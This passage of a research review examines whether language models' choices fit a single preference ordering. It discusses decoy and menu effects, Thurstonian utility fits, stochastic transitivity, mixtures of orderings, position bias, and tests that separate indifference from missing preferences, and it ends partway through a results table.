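The paraphrase took nearly all its share from the label it copied, just as the blue bus takes its riders from the red bus. This violation of IIA is harmless. Satisfying IIA would have been worse, because the correct label would have lost a quarter of its share to a rewording of a wrong answer.

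Other results showed less stability. When the list grew to 255 labels, mostly from unrelated subjects, the typical shift reached 1.0, and accuracy fell from 85.3 to 81.4 percent. A small Qwen model read all the labels in its prompt, which is closer to how the preference experiments work. It was less stable than Jev, and one added label moved its log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10.

Rajput and colleagues also found a way to remove the dependence on the menu. When they asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each label, the ratios between its "yes" scores hardly changed as they added more labels. But choosing the label with the highest "yes" score was right 8.7 percentage points less often than having Jev choose from the list.

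Language models acting as judges show a smaller effect. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) had judges pick the best of three chatbot answers, two from sibling models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the third from an unrelated model. In control menus, another unrelated model of similar strength replaced one sibling. This replacement should not change the odds between the third model and the remaining sibling, but it shifted them by an average of 0.10.

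Its design also deals with a problem that balancing the order doesn't fix. A judge that sometimes picks a slot whatever it contains pulls every option's share towards a half in a menu of two and towards a third in a menu of three, so the odds change even if its preferences don't. Replacing the third option instead of adding one keeps the menu the same length. Pooling many prompts creates a second problem. If two siblings do well or badly on the same prompts, the pooled odds can fail IIA even though every choice obeys it, much as the town's did.

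### Decoys

*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) directly tested regularity on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. The models played a recruiter filling six kinds of job. For a nursing post, the target had three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the competitor had six and three. The decoy had two and five, so the target beat it on both skills and the competitor on only one. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the choices over every order of the candidates, reading GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and sampling GPT-4 100 times per order.

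Adding the decoy raised the target's probability for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4, though the average increase was larger with GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where the target's probability also rose once the decoy had the same degree as the target. These increases violate regularity, and therefore IIA as well. A long warning about the decoy effect did not reliably reduce it.

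Both models had a strong position bias, but it doesn't explain the target's gain. If the bias had hidden a preference for the target in menus of two and weakened in menus of three, the target's average share would have risen whatever the third candidate was like. Instead, the competitor gained when the decoy was worse than the competitor rather than the target, and candidates worse than both had little effect. The result therefore depends on which candidate the decoy resembles and is worse than.

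It's less clear that the decoy overturned a preference. The prompt called the two skills equally important, and the target and competitor had mirror-image experience, so a recruiter following the instructions would have been indifferent between them. A policy with a complete ordering could break such a tie in favour of whichever candidate is clearly better than another candidate. In a few jobs, though, the models did not split evenly before the decoy was added, and a tie-breaking rule doesn't explain a rise in the target's share in those jobs.

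Itzhak and colleagues' mixed results on decoys and instruction tuning don't settle where the effect comes from, and there is little evidence from newer models. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) used a language model to guide the route choices of simulated commuters. Adding an inferior road that almost nobody used raised another road's share from 69 to 74 percent in one setting and from 55 to 66 percent in another. These increases look like failures of regularity, but each figure comes from the end of a simulation in which travellers learn over many rounds, so it is only indirect evidence about how the model would choose from a single menu.

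PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, the documentation for a software package, claims that adding an option can reverse a model's choice outright. GPT-4o-mini chose between workplace actions at temperature zero, and in 37 cases adding a third action reversed its choice between the first two. In the worked example, the model chose to phone-screen an applicant rather than put them on hold, but chose the hold when automatic rejection was also available. The documentation attributes this to the compromise effect, a tendency to choose options that lie between two extremes.

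But both times, the model picked the action that PrefGraph lists second. PrefGraph's documentation describes no shuffling, so a tendency to pick the second option would explain this example just as well. Such tendencies can be strong in menus of three. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), being listed first lowered a product's chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points, depending on which of six models was choosing. PrefGraph's reversals would violate the weak axiom if they persisted when the actions were reordered, but as they stand they are not good evidence of a menu effect.

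### Good inference from a poor view

One reply to all this comes from research on people. In a 2016 paper, *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, the psychologist Andrew Howes and his co-workers argued that menu effects can be the best available response to uncertainty. They considered a chooser who can calculate each option's value only roughly but can also see, with some error, which option is ahead on each attribute. Comparing the other options with a decoy helps such a chooser judge their value, even though the decoy itself isn't worth choosing.

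The nursing candidates make a simple example. Suppose a recruiter can see who has more of each skill but has no idea what a given number of years is worth. Let the worth of each skill be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In a pair, the better of two such values averages 2/3 and the worse 1/3. Among three, the averages are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Adding the two skills gives:

| Candidate | Expected worth without the decoy | Expected worth with the decoy |
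|---|---|---|
| Target | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/2 + 3/4 = 1.25 |
| Competitor | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 |
| Decoy | – | 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75 |

The recruiter starts out indifferent and should pick the target once the decoy appears. The recruiter's values stay the same, and the candidates have a complete ordering by true worth throughout. If a policy works like this, it violates regularity because it has poor access to the options' values, so the violations are not evidence that it lacks a ranking.

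The same arithmetic does less well at explaining the compromise effect, which GPT-4 showed signs of in the hiring study. If the third nurse has one year of clinical decision-making and eight of patient care, the target becomes the middle candidate on both skills, but all three candidates score exactly 1, so the middle one has no advantage. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves a related result for a rule that adds up each option's rank on each attribute. The rule produces the decoy effect but can never make a middle option the most popular. Howes and co-workers can explain the compromise effect, partly because they study gambles, where the chance of winning is multiplied by the prize. With multiplication, the middle option is worth 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 and each extreme one 3/4 × 1/4, or about 0.19.

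For models, this account predicts that menu effects will shrink as the options become easier to evaluate and disappear when the prompt states each option's value. It also predicts that adding an uninformative option will have no effect.

Some of the results fit this account. Jev chose more accurately from a list than by rating each label separately, as we would expect if comparisons supply information. But labels from unrelated subjects also changed its odds, and long lists of them made it less accurate, which is hard to call good inference. The account also doesn't obviously explain Buchanan and Foster's result. Their third portfolio was the worst of the three on both return and risk, so in the simple model above it would raise the other two equally and not change the choice between them.

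None of these experiments varied how precisely the model could judge the same set of options, so they don't test the central prediction. A direct test could keep the three nurses and state each one's overall score in the prompt, with the competitor slightly ahead of the target. A model that used the decoy only to compensate for uncertainty about the candidates' worth would then choose the competitor with or without the decoy. If adding the decoy still shifted the model's choice to the target, that uncertainty could not be the reason.

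## Can one ordering plus noise account for the choices?

Decoys and near-copies change a few choices, but a single ranking could still fit most of the others. To test this, researchers ask a model to compare many pairs of options and check whether its answers fit one list from best to worst, allowing for some noise. Language models do very well on some versions of this test and fail others, and the result depends heavily on what counts as noise.

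### The case for one ordering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for a single ordering. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, repeated each prompt ten times, and combined the answers into one probability per pair.

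They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which each outcome's value varies around its own mean μ with its own standard deviation σ. The disturbances are independent and follow the normal distribution, so

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into a probability of one half. The means give the ordering, and the standard deviations allow some outcomes to be noisier than others.

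Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs, fitted the model, and then asked mostly about pairs whose outcomes had close means and few comparisons so far. Outcomes with close means are the hardest to rank.

The fitted values predicted answers to pairs left out of the fit, more accurately for larger models. Cycles also became rarer as model size increased. When Mazeika and colleagues drew three outcomes at random, the probability of a cycle was below 1 percent for the largest models, compared with 25 percent if each choice were a coin flip.

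The ordering also carried over to other kinds of question. In one test with open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also partly predict the values from the models' internal activations.

Changing how the questions were presented seemed to make little difference to the fitted values. Versions of the questions were translated into six other languages, given typing errors, rephrased, labelled with words such as "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B", or placed after a long software task. When the values for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were refitted on each version, the means correlated highly across all of them. If the models built every choice afresh from cues in the prompt, there would be no obvious reason for their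 choices to be this consistent across such varied changes.

### What a good fit can hide

A low cycle rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because most sets of three outcomes are easy to rank. Suppose a model sorted the 500 outcomes into five tiers of 100, ranked the tiers perfectly, and flipped a coin between any two outcomes in the same tier. It would have no ranking for a fifth of all pairs, but just under 1 percent of random triples would form cycles. A cycle needs three outcomes from the same tier, which happens in about 4 percent of triples, and coin flips produce a cycle in a quarter of those.

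Similarly, two sets of values can be highly correlated and still order many pairs differently. If two versions of a question gave normally distributed values with a correlation of 0.95, they would still rank about one pair in ten in opposite orders. In the experiment that had models choose while writing news articles and Reddit posts, the overall ranking was stable but many individual ranks changed.

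When position decides a model's choice, averaging over the two orders hides this and makes the outcomes look nearly tied in the fit. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such choices as indifference, but a model that could not compare the outcomes at all might produce the same average.

The standard deviations can also hide failures. If a model cannot place an outcome in its ranking, its choices involving that outcome may be unpredictable. The fit can then give the outcome a large σ, which pulls its probabilities towards one half against everything else, so the failure counts as noise. The reported accuracy depends only on which outcome the model favours, so a split of 51 to 49 counts the same as one of 99 to 1.

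The results are less favorable on a harder test. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, put five moral questions to 39 models, including whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, the models chose from 100 ready-made sets of five answers, with each answer on a scale from 0 to 5. All the sets satisfied a constraint that forced trade-offs between the questions, so the models could not simply give their preferred answer to each one.

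Seror tested the choices against the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which extends the weak axiom to chains of choices. If choices satisfy it, a single utility function can explain all of them. To pass, a model only had to come closer to satisfying the axiom than most simulated agents choosing at random from the same menus. Two models beat 99 percent of the random agents, seven beat 95 percent and nine beat 90 percent.

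If all 39 models had chosen at random, we would expect about two to pass at the 95 percent level and four at the 90 percent level. Some models therefore seem to have a degree of moral consistency, but this test cannot distinguish the other 30 from random choice. That isn't strong evidence that they lack an ordering. As Seror notes, the 100 options may leave out the one a consistent model would have chosen, which can make it look inconsistent. Comparing 100 lists of five numbers is also difficult, and these models, among them Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, are now old.

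### How consistent must noisy choices be?

A noisy agent will sometimes contradict itself even if it has a perfect ranking, so a test needs to say what pattern of probabilities the ranking allows. Write P(X, Y) for the probability of choosing job X over job Y, and suppose that P(X, Y) and P(Y, Z) are both at least one half. Stochastic transitivity comes in three strengths:

| Condition | What it requires of P(X, Z) |
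|---|---|
| Weak | At least one half |
| Moderate | At least the smaller of P(X, Y) and P(Y, Z) |
| Strong | At least the larger of P(X, Y) and P(Y, Z) |

Ignoring exact ties, weak stochastic transitivity means that the majority choices contain no cycle. The strong condition follows if the noise on each option is independent and comes from the same distribution. The probability of a choice then depends only on the gap in value and rises with it. The gap between X and Z is the sum of the gaps between X and Y and between Y and Z, so it is at least as large as either.

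A single ordering can break the strong condition if some options are noisier than others. Suppose the three jobs have mean values of 2, 1 and 0 in a Thurstonian model, with standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Then P(X, Y) is 0.69, P(Y, Z) is 0.92 and P(X, Z) is 0.83, but the strong condition requires P(X, Z) to be at least 0.92. The agent ranks X above Y and Y above Z throughout, but its value for X varies so much that it sometimes chooses Z over X. This could easily happen with a language model if X were vaguely described and the model filled in the details differently each time.

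The Thurstonian model can't break the moderate condition, however large the differences in noise. Let a and b be the gaps in mean value from X to Y and from Y to Z, and let s be the standard deviation of the difference between two options' values. For independent disturbances, s(X, Z) is never more than s(X, Y) + s(Y, Z). So

(a + b) / s(X, Z) ≥ (a + b) / [s(X, Y) + s(Y, Z)]

and the right-hand side is at least as large as the smaller of a/s(X, Y) and b/s(Y, Z). P(X, Z) is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two probabilities.

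Correlated disturbances can break all three conditions. Suppose an agent draws one of the orderings XYZ, YZX and ZXY with equal probability each time it chooses. It picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two thirds of the time. The majority choices form a cycle, yet this is still a random utility model, because the agent always chooses the option with the highest value at that moment. All that remains is the requirement that

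P(X, Z) ≥ P(X, Y) + P(Y, Z) − 1

which holds because every ordering that puts X above Y and Y above Z also puts X above Z.

### One noisy ordering or several?

Several orderings inside one model would explain some inconsistencies that identical noise cannot. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that language models have several orderings. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit (from the Moral Machine experiment), which US city was larger, or which isotope had the longer half-life. They used four prompts for each task and presented each pair in both orders.

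For each of the 19,600 triples in a list, the study measured how far the choice probabilities fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. It compared the average shortfall with that in data simulated from a single ordering, where the probability of choosing one item over another could rise in any way with the gap between their values. Because the items' true values are unknown, the study used each item's average share of wins instead.

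The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases, and it remained larger within individual combinations of prompt and order. The middle column below gives the typical excess within these combinations, in percentage points of probability, for 27 of the 28 pairings of model and task.

| Task | Excess shortfall, lowest to highest model | Estimated number of orderings, lowest to highest model |
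|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.1 to 5.8 | 1.0 to 3.5 |
| Moral Machine | 2.6 to 9.2 | 1.0 to 4.9 |
| City populations | 0.02 to 6.3 | 1.0 to 4.9 |
| Half-lives | 1.9 to 7.7 | 1.0 to 4.5 |

The last column is an estimate from a mixture model, in which each answer follows one of up to five orderings or is a coin flip. The estimate is 1 when one ordering has all the weight, and 2 when two orderings share it equally. The mixture usually predicted pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ordering with identical noise. It improved predictions most on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

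The mixture model gives a sensible result on data that certainly contain several orderings. It estimated 2.6 orderings for human answers to the Moral Machine, which come from many people. The most common ordering favored children and pregnant women, and the next most common favored doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had one ordering, which resembled the most common human one.

But Chawla and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no single ordering, however noisy, can explain the models' choices. They treat strong stochastic transitivity as a property of all random utility models, and cite Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model as one of them. The property holds when the noise is identical and independent, but the example with unequal noise violates it by 9 percentage points. The largest excess in the table is about the same size, but it is an average over all triples, so unequal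 noise would have to be widespread to produce it.

Unequal noise is particularly plausible for the city populations. In the mixture model fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers, two orderings with a combined weight of 41 percent put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the most heavily weighted ordering put it 41st. If Denver were the only city to move between orderings, one ordering with a very noisy value for Denver would describe the choices just as well. Chawla and colleagues attribute such results on factual questions to confusion about particular items.

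The paper's own estimates also suggest that several orderings cannot fully explain the violations. In eight of the 28 model-task pairs, the mixture put nearly all its weight on one ordering, but strong stochastic transitivity still failed. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had a single ordering and one of the largest excesses, 7.7 percentage points. A single ordering with identical noise and some coin flips cannot produce violations like these. Estimates near five orderings are also doubtful, because five was the maximum and the method recovered five orderings less reliably than four in simulations.

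Looking at one prompt and one order at a time does not rule out position bias either. Each pair appears in only one order, so a position bonus helps some items and hurts others. Suppose job X is worth 0.4 more than Y in log-odds, Y is worth 0.4 more than Z, and coming first adds 1.0. If Z comes first whenever it appears and X comes before Y, the policy picks X over Y 80 percent of the time, Z over Y 65 percent and Z over X 55 percent. The strong condition requires Z to beat Y at least 80 percent of the time, so it fails by 15 percentage points even though the policy has one ordering and a constant bonus.

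The option labels could have a similar effect. Chawla and colleagues drew a random pair of letters to label each pair of items, so a model biased towards certain letters would be pushed in different directions on different comparisons. They described a control for this but did not run it. Buchanan and Foster found that random labels had little effect, so this bias may not matter much.

Chawla and colleagues combined both presentation orders, which would have averaged out a constant position bonus. But they also combined the four prompts, which might elicit different preference orderings. Combining the two presentation orders within each prompt would avoid both problems. They describe a way to average over the presentation orders, but their detailed results cover only single orders.

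One of their examples counts against the Thurstonian model. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. No set of mean values fits that cycle, however unequal the noise. But one cycle among 19,600 triples is not much evidence, especially if it comes from combined prompts, and Chawla and colleagues do not say how many others there were. They also did not compare their mixture with a single ordering that has a separate noise level for each item, which would add only one parameter per item and would be the fairest alternative to test.

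### Orderly directions, disorderly strengths

Exact probabilities allow a cleaner test because they contain no sampling noise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) read them from five models that answered without reasoning first. Each question asked which of two situations was morally worse. The situations came in six blocks of seven, from the most to the least serious, and each situation in a block violated a different principle, such as loyalty, fairness or physical care. Every pair within a block appeared in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities per model and 60 sets in all.

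A set fits one ranking if the majority choices contain no cycle. It fits firmly if the model also follows the ranking with at least 90 percent probability on every pair. It fits a mixture if drawing from several rankings could produce exactly the model's choice probabilities.

| Model | Sets that fit one ranking (of 12) | Sets that fit one ranking firmly | Sets that fit a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
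| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

No model's choices fit a single ranking in all 12 sets, and Wasson and colleagues describe the structure in the choices as partial and unstable. But this is a demanding test, because one cycle among a set's 35 triples fails it. Sixty percent of these sets contain no cycle, compared with 0.24 percent of all possible patterns of 21 choices. Their detailed results list 39 cycles among 2,100 triples, or 1.9 percent. That is not far from the rate Mazeika and colleagues reported for their largest models, even though the situations here were chosen to be similar in seriousness and the choices were not averaged over the two orders.

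The 13 sets that fitted a mixture of rankings give less support to the idea of several orderings than their number suggests, because all 13 also fitted a single ranking. Drawing from several rankings therefore never explained a cycle that a single ranking could not. The other 47 sets fitted no mixture. Any set of fixed values with random disturbances amounts to a mixture of rankings, so taken literally these 47 sets rule out every random utility model, including the Thurstonian model with unequal noise and Chawla and colleagues' mixture.

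Taking the failures literally may be a mistake, because a set can fail by a tiny amount. If a model picks X over Y and Y over Z 99 percent of the time each, it must pick X over Z at least 98 percent of the time to pass the mixture test, and 97 percent would count as a failure. At least three sets firmly followed one ranking and still failed. Wasson and colleagues report which sets failed but not by how much, so we can't tell how many of the failures are important.

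In 23 sets, the model's majority choices formed a ranking, but its choice probabilities did not fit any mixture. Buchanan and Foster described a similar pattern. Adding a useless third portfolio changed the odds between the other two but, in their view, mostly did not change the ordering.

Even choices that form a complete ranking can depend on the order of the options. In the most serious block, Grok 4.1 Fast gave a complete ranking in each order, and one of the two sets of choices passed all three tests. But the model reversed 20 of its 21 choices when the order was swapped. A model that always picks the first situation will produce a perfect ranking if the experiment lists the principles in a consistent sequence, so transitive choices in a single order are not good evidence that a model ranks the options. Across all the models, 26 of the 30 blocks produced a different ranking, or different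 cycles, after the swap.

A few cycles appeared in both orders. In the second block, GPT-5.2 judged interrupting a mayor's speech worse than telling a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog. It judged that insult worse than a former general's announcement that he would never buy an American product, and the announcement worse than the interruption. DeepSeek V3.2 had the same cycle. Llama 4 Maverick had two others, one in the first block and one in the fourth.

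A position bonus that is the same in both orders cannot explain these four cases. Averaging the log-odds over the two orders cancels such a bonus, and because each choice was the same in both orders, the averages still form a cycle. These cases therefore count against the Thurstonian model, but they are only four of 1,050 triples, and some of the choices may have been close to even.

Pooling the data makes the models look more consistent. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities across all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of them, although none of its individual sets fitted a mixture. Pooling can produce a fit that no individual set shows, but it can't remove one that every set shows, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture.

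GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is the same as its ranking in both orders of the fourth block, which contradicts the paper's claim that the pooled rankings matched none of the individual ones. The pooled ranking also ranks principles, while the blocks contain different situations. A model could have one stable ranking of all 42 situations in which some loyalty violations are worse than unfair acts and others are not.

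### Could both studies be right?

Pooling may explain much of the disagreement about mixtures. Chawla and colleagues fitted their orderings to answers combined from four prompts and both orders, while Wasson and colleagues tested each set separately. If each prompt produced a different ordering, the combined answers would look like a mixture, although the answers to any one prompt would not. The model would then have several orderings, with the context determining which one it uses, rather than drawing one at random for each answer.

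Whether a model reasons before answering could also matter. Some of Chawla and colleagues' models do, including DeepSeek-R1 14B. The reasoning might prioritize protecting the young in one response and obeying traffic signals in the next, so responses to the same prompt could follow different orderings. When a model answers with its first token, the prompt determines its scores, and no earlier random step could select an ordering. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 14B answers without it and still had an estimated 4.5 orderings on half-lives.

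The two studies also set different standards. A mixture can predict choices better than a single ordering with identical noise and still fail an exact test, if both leave something out. One thing they leave out is a disturbance that belongs to a comparison rather than to either option:

log-odds of X over Y = u(X) − u(Y) + e(X, Y)

Here u is a stable value and e is a shift specific to that pair. For example, comparing an insult with an interruption might bring to mind hurt feelings, while comparing the interruption with the general's announcement brings to mind public duty. If the shifts are smaller than most gaps in value, most choices will follow the ranking, but their strengths will be irregular, and cycles will occasionally appear among closely matched options. This would fit Wasson and colleagues' results fairly well and would also produce the low cycle rates in *Utility Engineering*.

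Whether that counts as one ordering plus noise depends on how e changes with the wording. An experimenter could rewrite the three situations in GPT-5.2's cycle in many equivalent ways and average the log-odds for each pair over both orders. If the cycle disappeared, the shifts would have been noise from particular wordings. If it remained, no single set of values would account for the choices among those three situations, even if one accounted for almost all the others.

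### Telling a mixture from a cycle

Probabilities for pairs cannot always show whether an agent has several orderings or one circular preference. An agent that draws with equal probability from the orderings XYZ, YZX and ZXY picks X over Y two thirds of the time, and does the same for Y over Z and Z over X. An agent that always prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, but makes a mistake on a third of its choices for each pair, has the same probabilities.

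The psychologist Michael Birnbaum developed a sharper method for studying people's choices, called the true-and-error model. Participants make each choice at least twice in a session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed during a session and that errors are independent. If the error rate for a choice is e, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so researchers can estimate e from the rate of disagreement. They can then estimate how often people have each pattern of true preferences, including circular ones.

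This method separates the two agents as long as the one with several orderings keeps the same ordering for a whole session. That agent then answers repeated questions the same way within a session, and its answers never form a cycle. The agent with circular preferences contradicts itself on 44 percent of repeated questions, and its answers to the three questions, counting one answer to each, form a cycle in a third of sessions.

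In their work with language models, Mazeika, Chawla, Wasson and their colleagues all used the probabilities for pairs instead of this method. Those probabilities discard the pattern of answers within a session.

Adapting it to models would require deciding what counts as a session. Separate calls share no memory, so there is no reason to expect an ordering drawn in one call to persist in the next. If all the questions are in one conversation, the model can see and copy its earlier answers, which would make errors look rarer than they are.

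A better equivalent might be a fixed context, such as one system prompt or writing task. Within that context, the experimenter would ask about every pair in both orders and at least two wordings, using a separate call for each question. They would then repeat this in many contexts. If the estimated true preferences were transitive in each context but differed between contexts, the model would have several orderings. If circular preferences persisted within single contexts, switching between orderings could not explain them.

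## Do order-driven choices show indifference or a missing preference?

A model that answers "A" in both orders of two options may value them equally, slightly prefer one but not by enough to outweigh a bias towards A, or have no ranking and choose by the label. Only a model of the last kind lacks a complete ordering and would therefore not be covered by a theorem that assumes one.

### The case for indifference

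In an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues argue that order-driven choices show indifference. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders. In either order, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000 and always picks A there because a forced choice gives it no other way to express indifference.

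Mazeika and colleagues give two further reasons. When a model had no clear favourite in a pair, it tended to pick the same label, A for GPT-4o and B for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as we might expect of a placeholder answer. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted values much better at predicting choices left out of the fit, across a wide range of models. The researchers call this strong evidence that order effects are "a learned mechanism for indicating neutrality".

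Averaging over both orders cancels a position bias whatever its cause, so the better fit doesn't show that order-driven choices reflect indifference. The fit would also improve if the model had an unrelated habit of favouring A, or if it couldn't rank some pairs and averaging made them look tied. The result does support the paper's weaker claim that order effects don't show a lack of meaningful preferences. If label bias alone produced the answers, removing it would leave nothing to predict.

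The habit of always picking A also need not be a learned signal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people who compare responses for reward training usually have to pick one, even if they find the two incomparable. These people may pick differently next time, and the paper proves that this makes them look irrational to a machine that learns from their choices. A reward model fitted to such choices would probably score the two responses about equally. With almost no reward gap, the tuned model would keep whatever label bias it started with. Always picking A would then mark the pairs that people couldn't rank, even though the model hadn't learned to express anything by it.

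### Sweetening the money

If GPT-4o values the car at exactly $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car and the car over $2,900. The three amounts Mazeika and colleagues used are too far apart to test this. If GPT-4o still answered A in both orders when the car was compared with $2,500 and with $3,500, it could not be indifferent in both comparisons unless it was also indifferent between $2,500 and $3,500.

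In a forced choice, a complete ordering with a label bias can produce the same answers as a preferential gap, so a model may have no gap even if such a sweetening leaves its answers unchanged. Suppose a policy's log-odds for taking m dollars over the car are 2 ln(m/3000), and label A adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds of the option that carries it. The table compares this policy with one that has a gap from $1,500 to $6,000 and chooses by label within it.

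| Money offered | Takes money when it is A | Takes money when it is B | Order-corrected log-odds for money | The same, for the policy with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 31% | 3% | −2.2 | below 0 |
| $2,000 | 64% | 10% | −0.8 | 0 |
| $3,000 | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| $4,500 | 90% | 36% | 0.8 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 98% | 74% | 2.4 | above 0 |

At temperature zero, where a policy gives its most likely answer, the first policy answers A in both orders for every amount between $1,500 and $6,000. It takes the car at $1,000 and the money at $10,000, as GPT-4o does. Yet it has a complete ordering, and $3,000 is the only amount it values exactly as much as the car.

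An experimenter can distinguish the two policies by their order-corrected log-odds, which rise steadily with the amount of money for the first policy and stay flat inside the band for the second. The rise is easy to miss in sampled answers. Increasing the amount from $3,000 to $3,300 raises the first policy's share of money choices from 80 to 83 percent when money is option A, and the experimenter would need nearly 3,000 answers at each amount to have a good chance of detecting that difference. If the model's weights are public, the experimenter can read the log-odds directly.

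A flat stretch could also mean that the policy is insensitive to the amounts. The experimenter should check that it firmly chooses $4,500 over $2,000 when offered the two. If it does, and both amounts have the same log-odds against the car, a gap is the natural explanation.

A steady rise in the log-odds is less conclusive. Suppose a policy weighs cash against transport in several ways and ranks two options only when all the weightings agree. If it has to choose when they disagree, it might pick a weighting at random. More of the weightings will favour the money at $4,500 than at $2,000, so the log-odds of choosing the money will rise even though the policy has no ranking of the two options in that range.

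A good experiment would use an open-weight model and a fully described car, since "a car" could be almost anything. The model would choose between the car and perhaps twenty cash amounts from $500 to $20,000, with the options in both orders and the question in several equivalent wordings. It would also choose between cash and something for which a preference gap is implausible, such as a gift card that any shop accepts. There would be good evidence of a gap for the car if the log-odds of choosing cash rose throughout the range against the gift card but levelled off in the middle against the car, and slightly improving the car made no difference in that flat stretch.

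### Letting the model say "either"

In 2006, the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed how choices can distinguish indifference from indecision when an agent may name every option it would be willing to take. The agent is indifferent between two options only if they are interchangeable in every menu. Suppose an agent would take either a car or $3,000, and either the car or $3,500, but never $3,000 when $3,500 is available. The car and $3,000 are then not interchangeable, so the agent is undecided between them rather than indifferent.

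Each forced choice gives only one answer. If we count an option as acceptable whenever a model sometimes picks it, any model with a complete but noisy ordering will look undecided. At every amount, the first policy in the table sometimes takes the money and sometimes takes the car.

Experimenters could address this by adding "no preference" to the list of answers, but models may choose it even when they have a preference. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested a similar option using preferences stated in the prompt. They gave four models incomplete rankings and asked whether one item was preferred to another. Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise questions that had no answer, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer when the ranking did settle the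 question. An experimenter would therefore need to check how often a model chooses "no preference" for pairs it clearly ranks.

They also asked about bundles of items where neither bundle was better item by item. All four models almost always ranked the bundles by their best item, even when that meant favouring a single item over a bundle of twenty, and they rarely said they were making an assumption. The questions were about someone else's preferences, but if models treat their own choices the same way, a tidy ranking could hide missing preferences.

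Existing completeness scores wouldn't detect such gaps. Mazeika and colleagues correctly define completeness to include indifference, but they measure it by how confidently a model chooses on average, which is a measure of decisiveness. A model exactly indifferent among all 500 outcomes would have a complete ordering but get the lowest possible score. A model with gaps everywhere would score very well if it always filled them using the same rule about the options' content. Buchanan and Foster's index only counts valid answers, so it wouldn't detect gaps either.

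### When the improved option loses

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closest to running a large sweetening experiment. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, to make seven-step ladders. One ladder runs from ten minutes of a faint flicker of contentment to ten minutes of the most intense happiness of someone's life. They kept only ladders whose steps GPT-5.5 put in the intended order. Sixteen model configurations then compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes, ten times in each presentation order.

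If a model prefers A to B, and an improved version A+ to A, it should also prefer A+ to B, because choosing B over A+ would complete a cycle. The model should therefore never choose the ladder's outcome less often as that outcome improves.

When the models compared two steps directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time. But when they compared the steps with a fixed outcome, only 59.5 percent of the choice-probability curves never fell as the steps improved. Turning on reasoning raised this share by 17 to 33 percentage points in the three GPT-5.4 models but lowered it from 79.5 to 70.7 percent in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. In an example from the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between ten minutes of human happiness and saving one alligator. The happiness option was improved six times, and the model became less likely to choose it after two of those improvements,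 including the last.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are. But their main score is hard to interpret because a completely flat curve passes. The second column below gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves that rise significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
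| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
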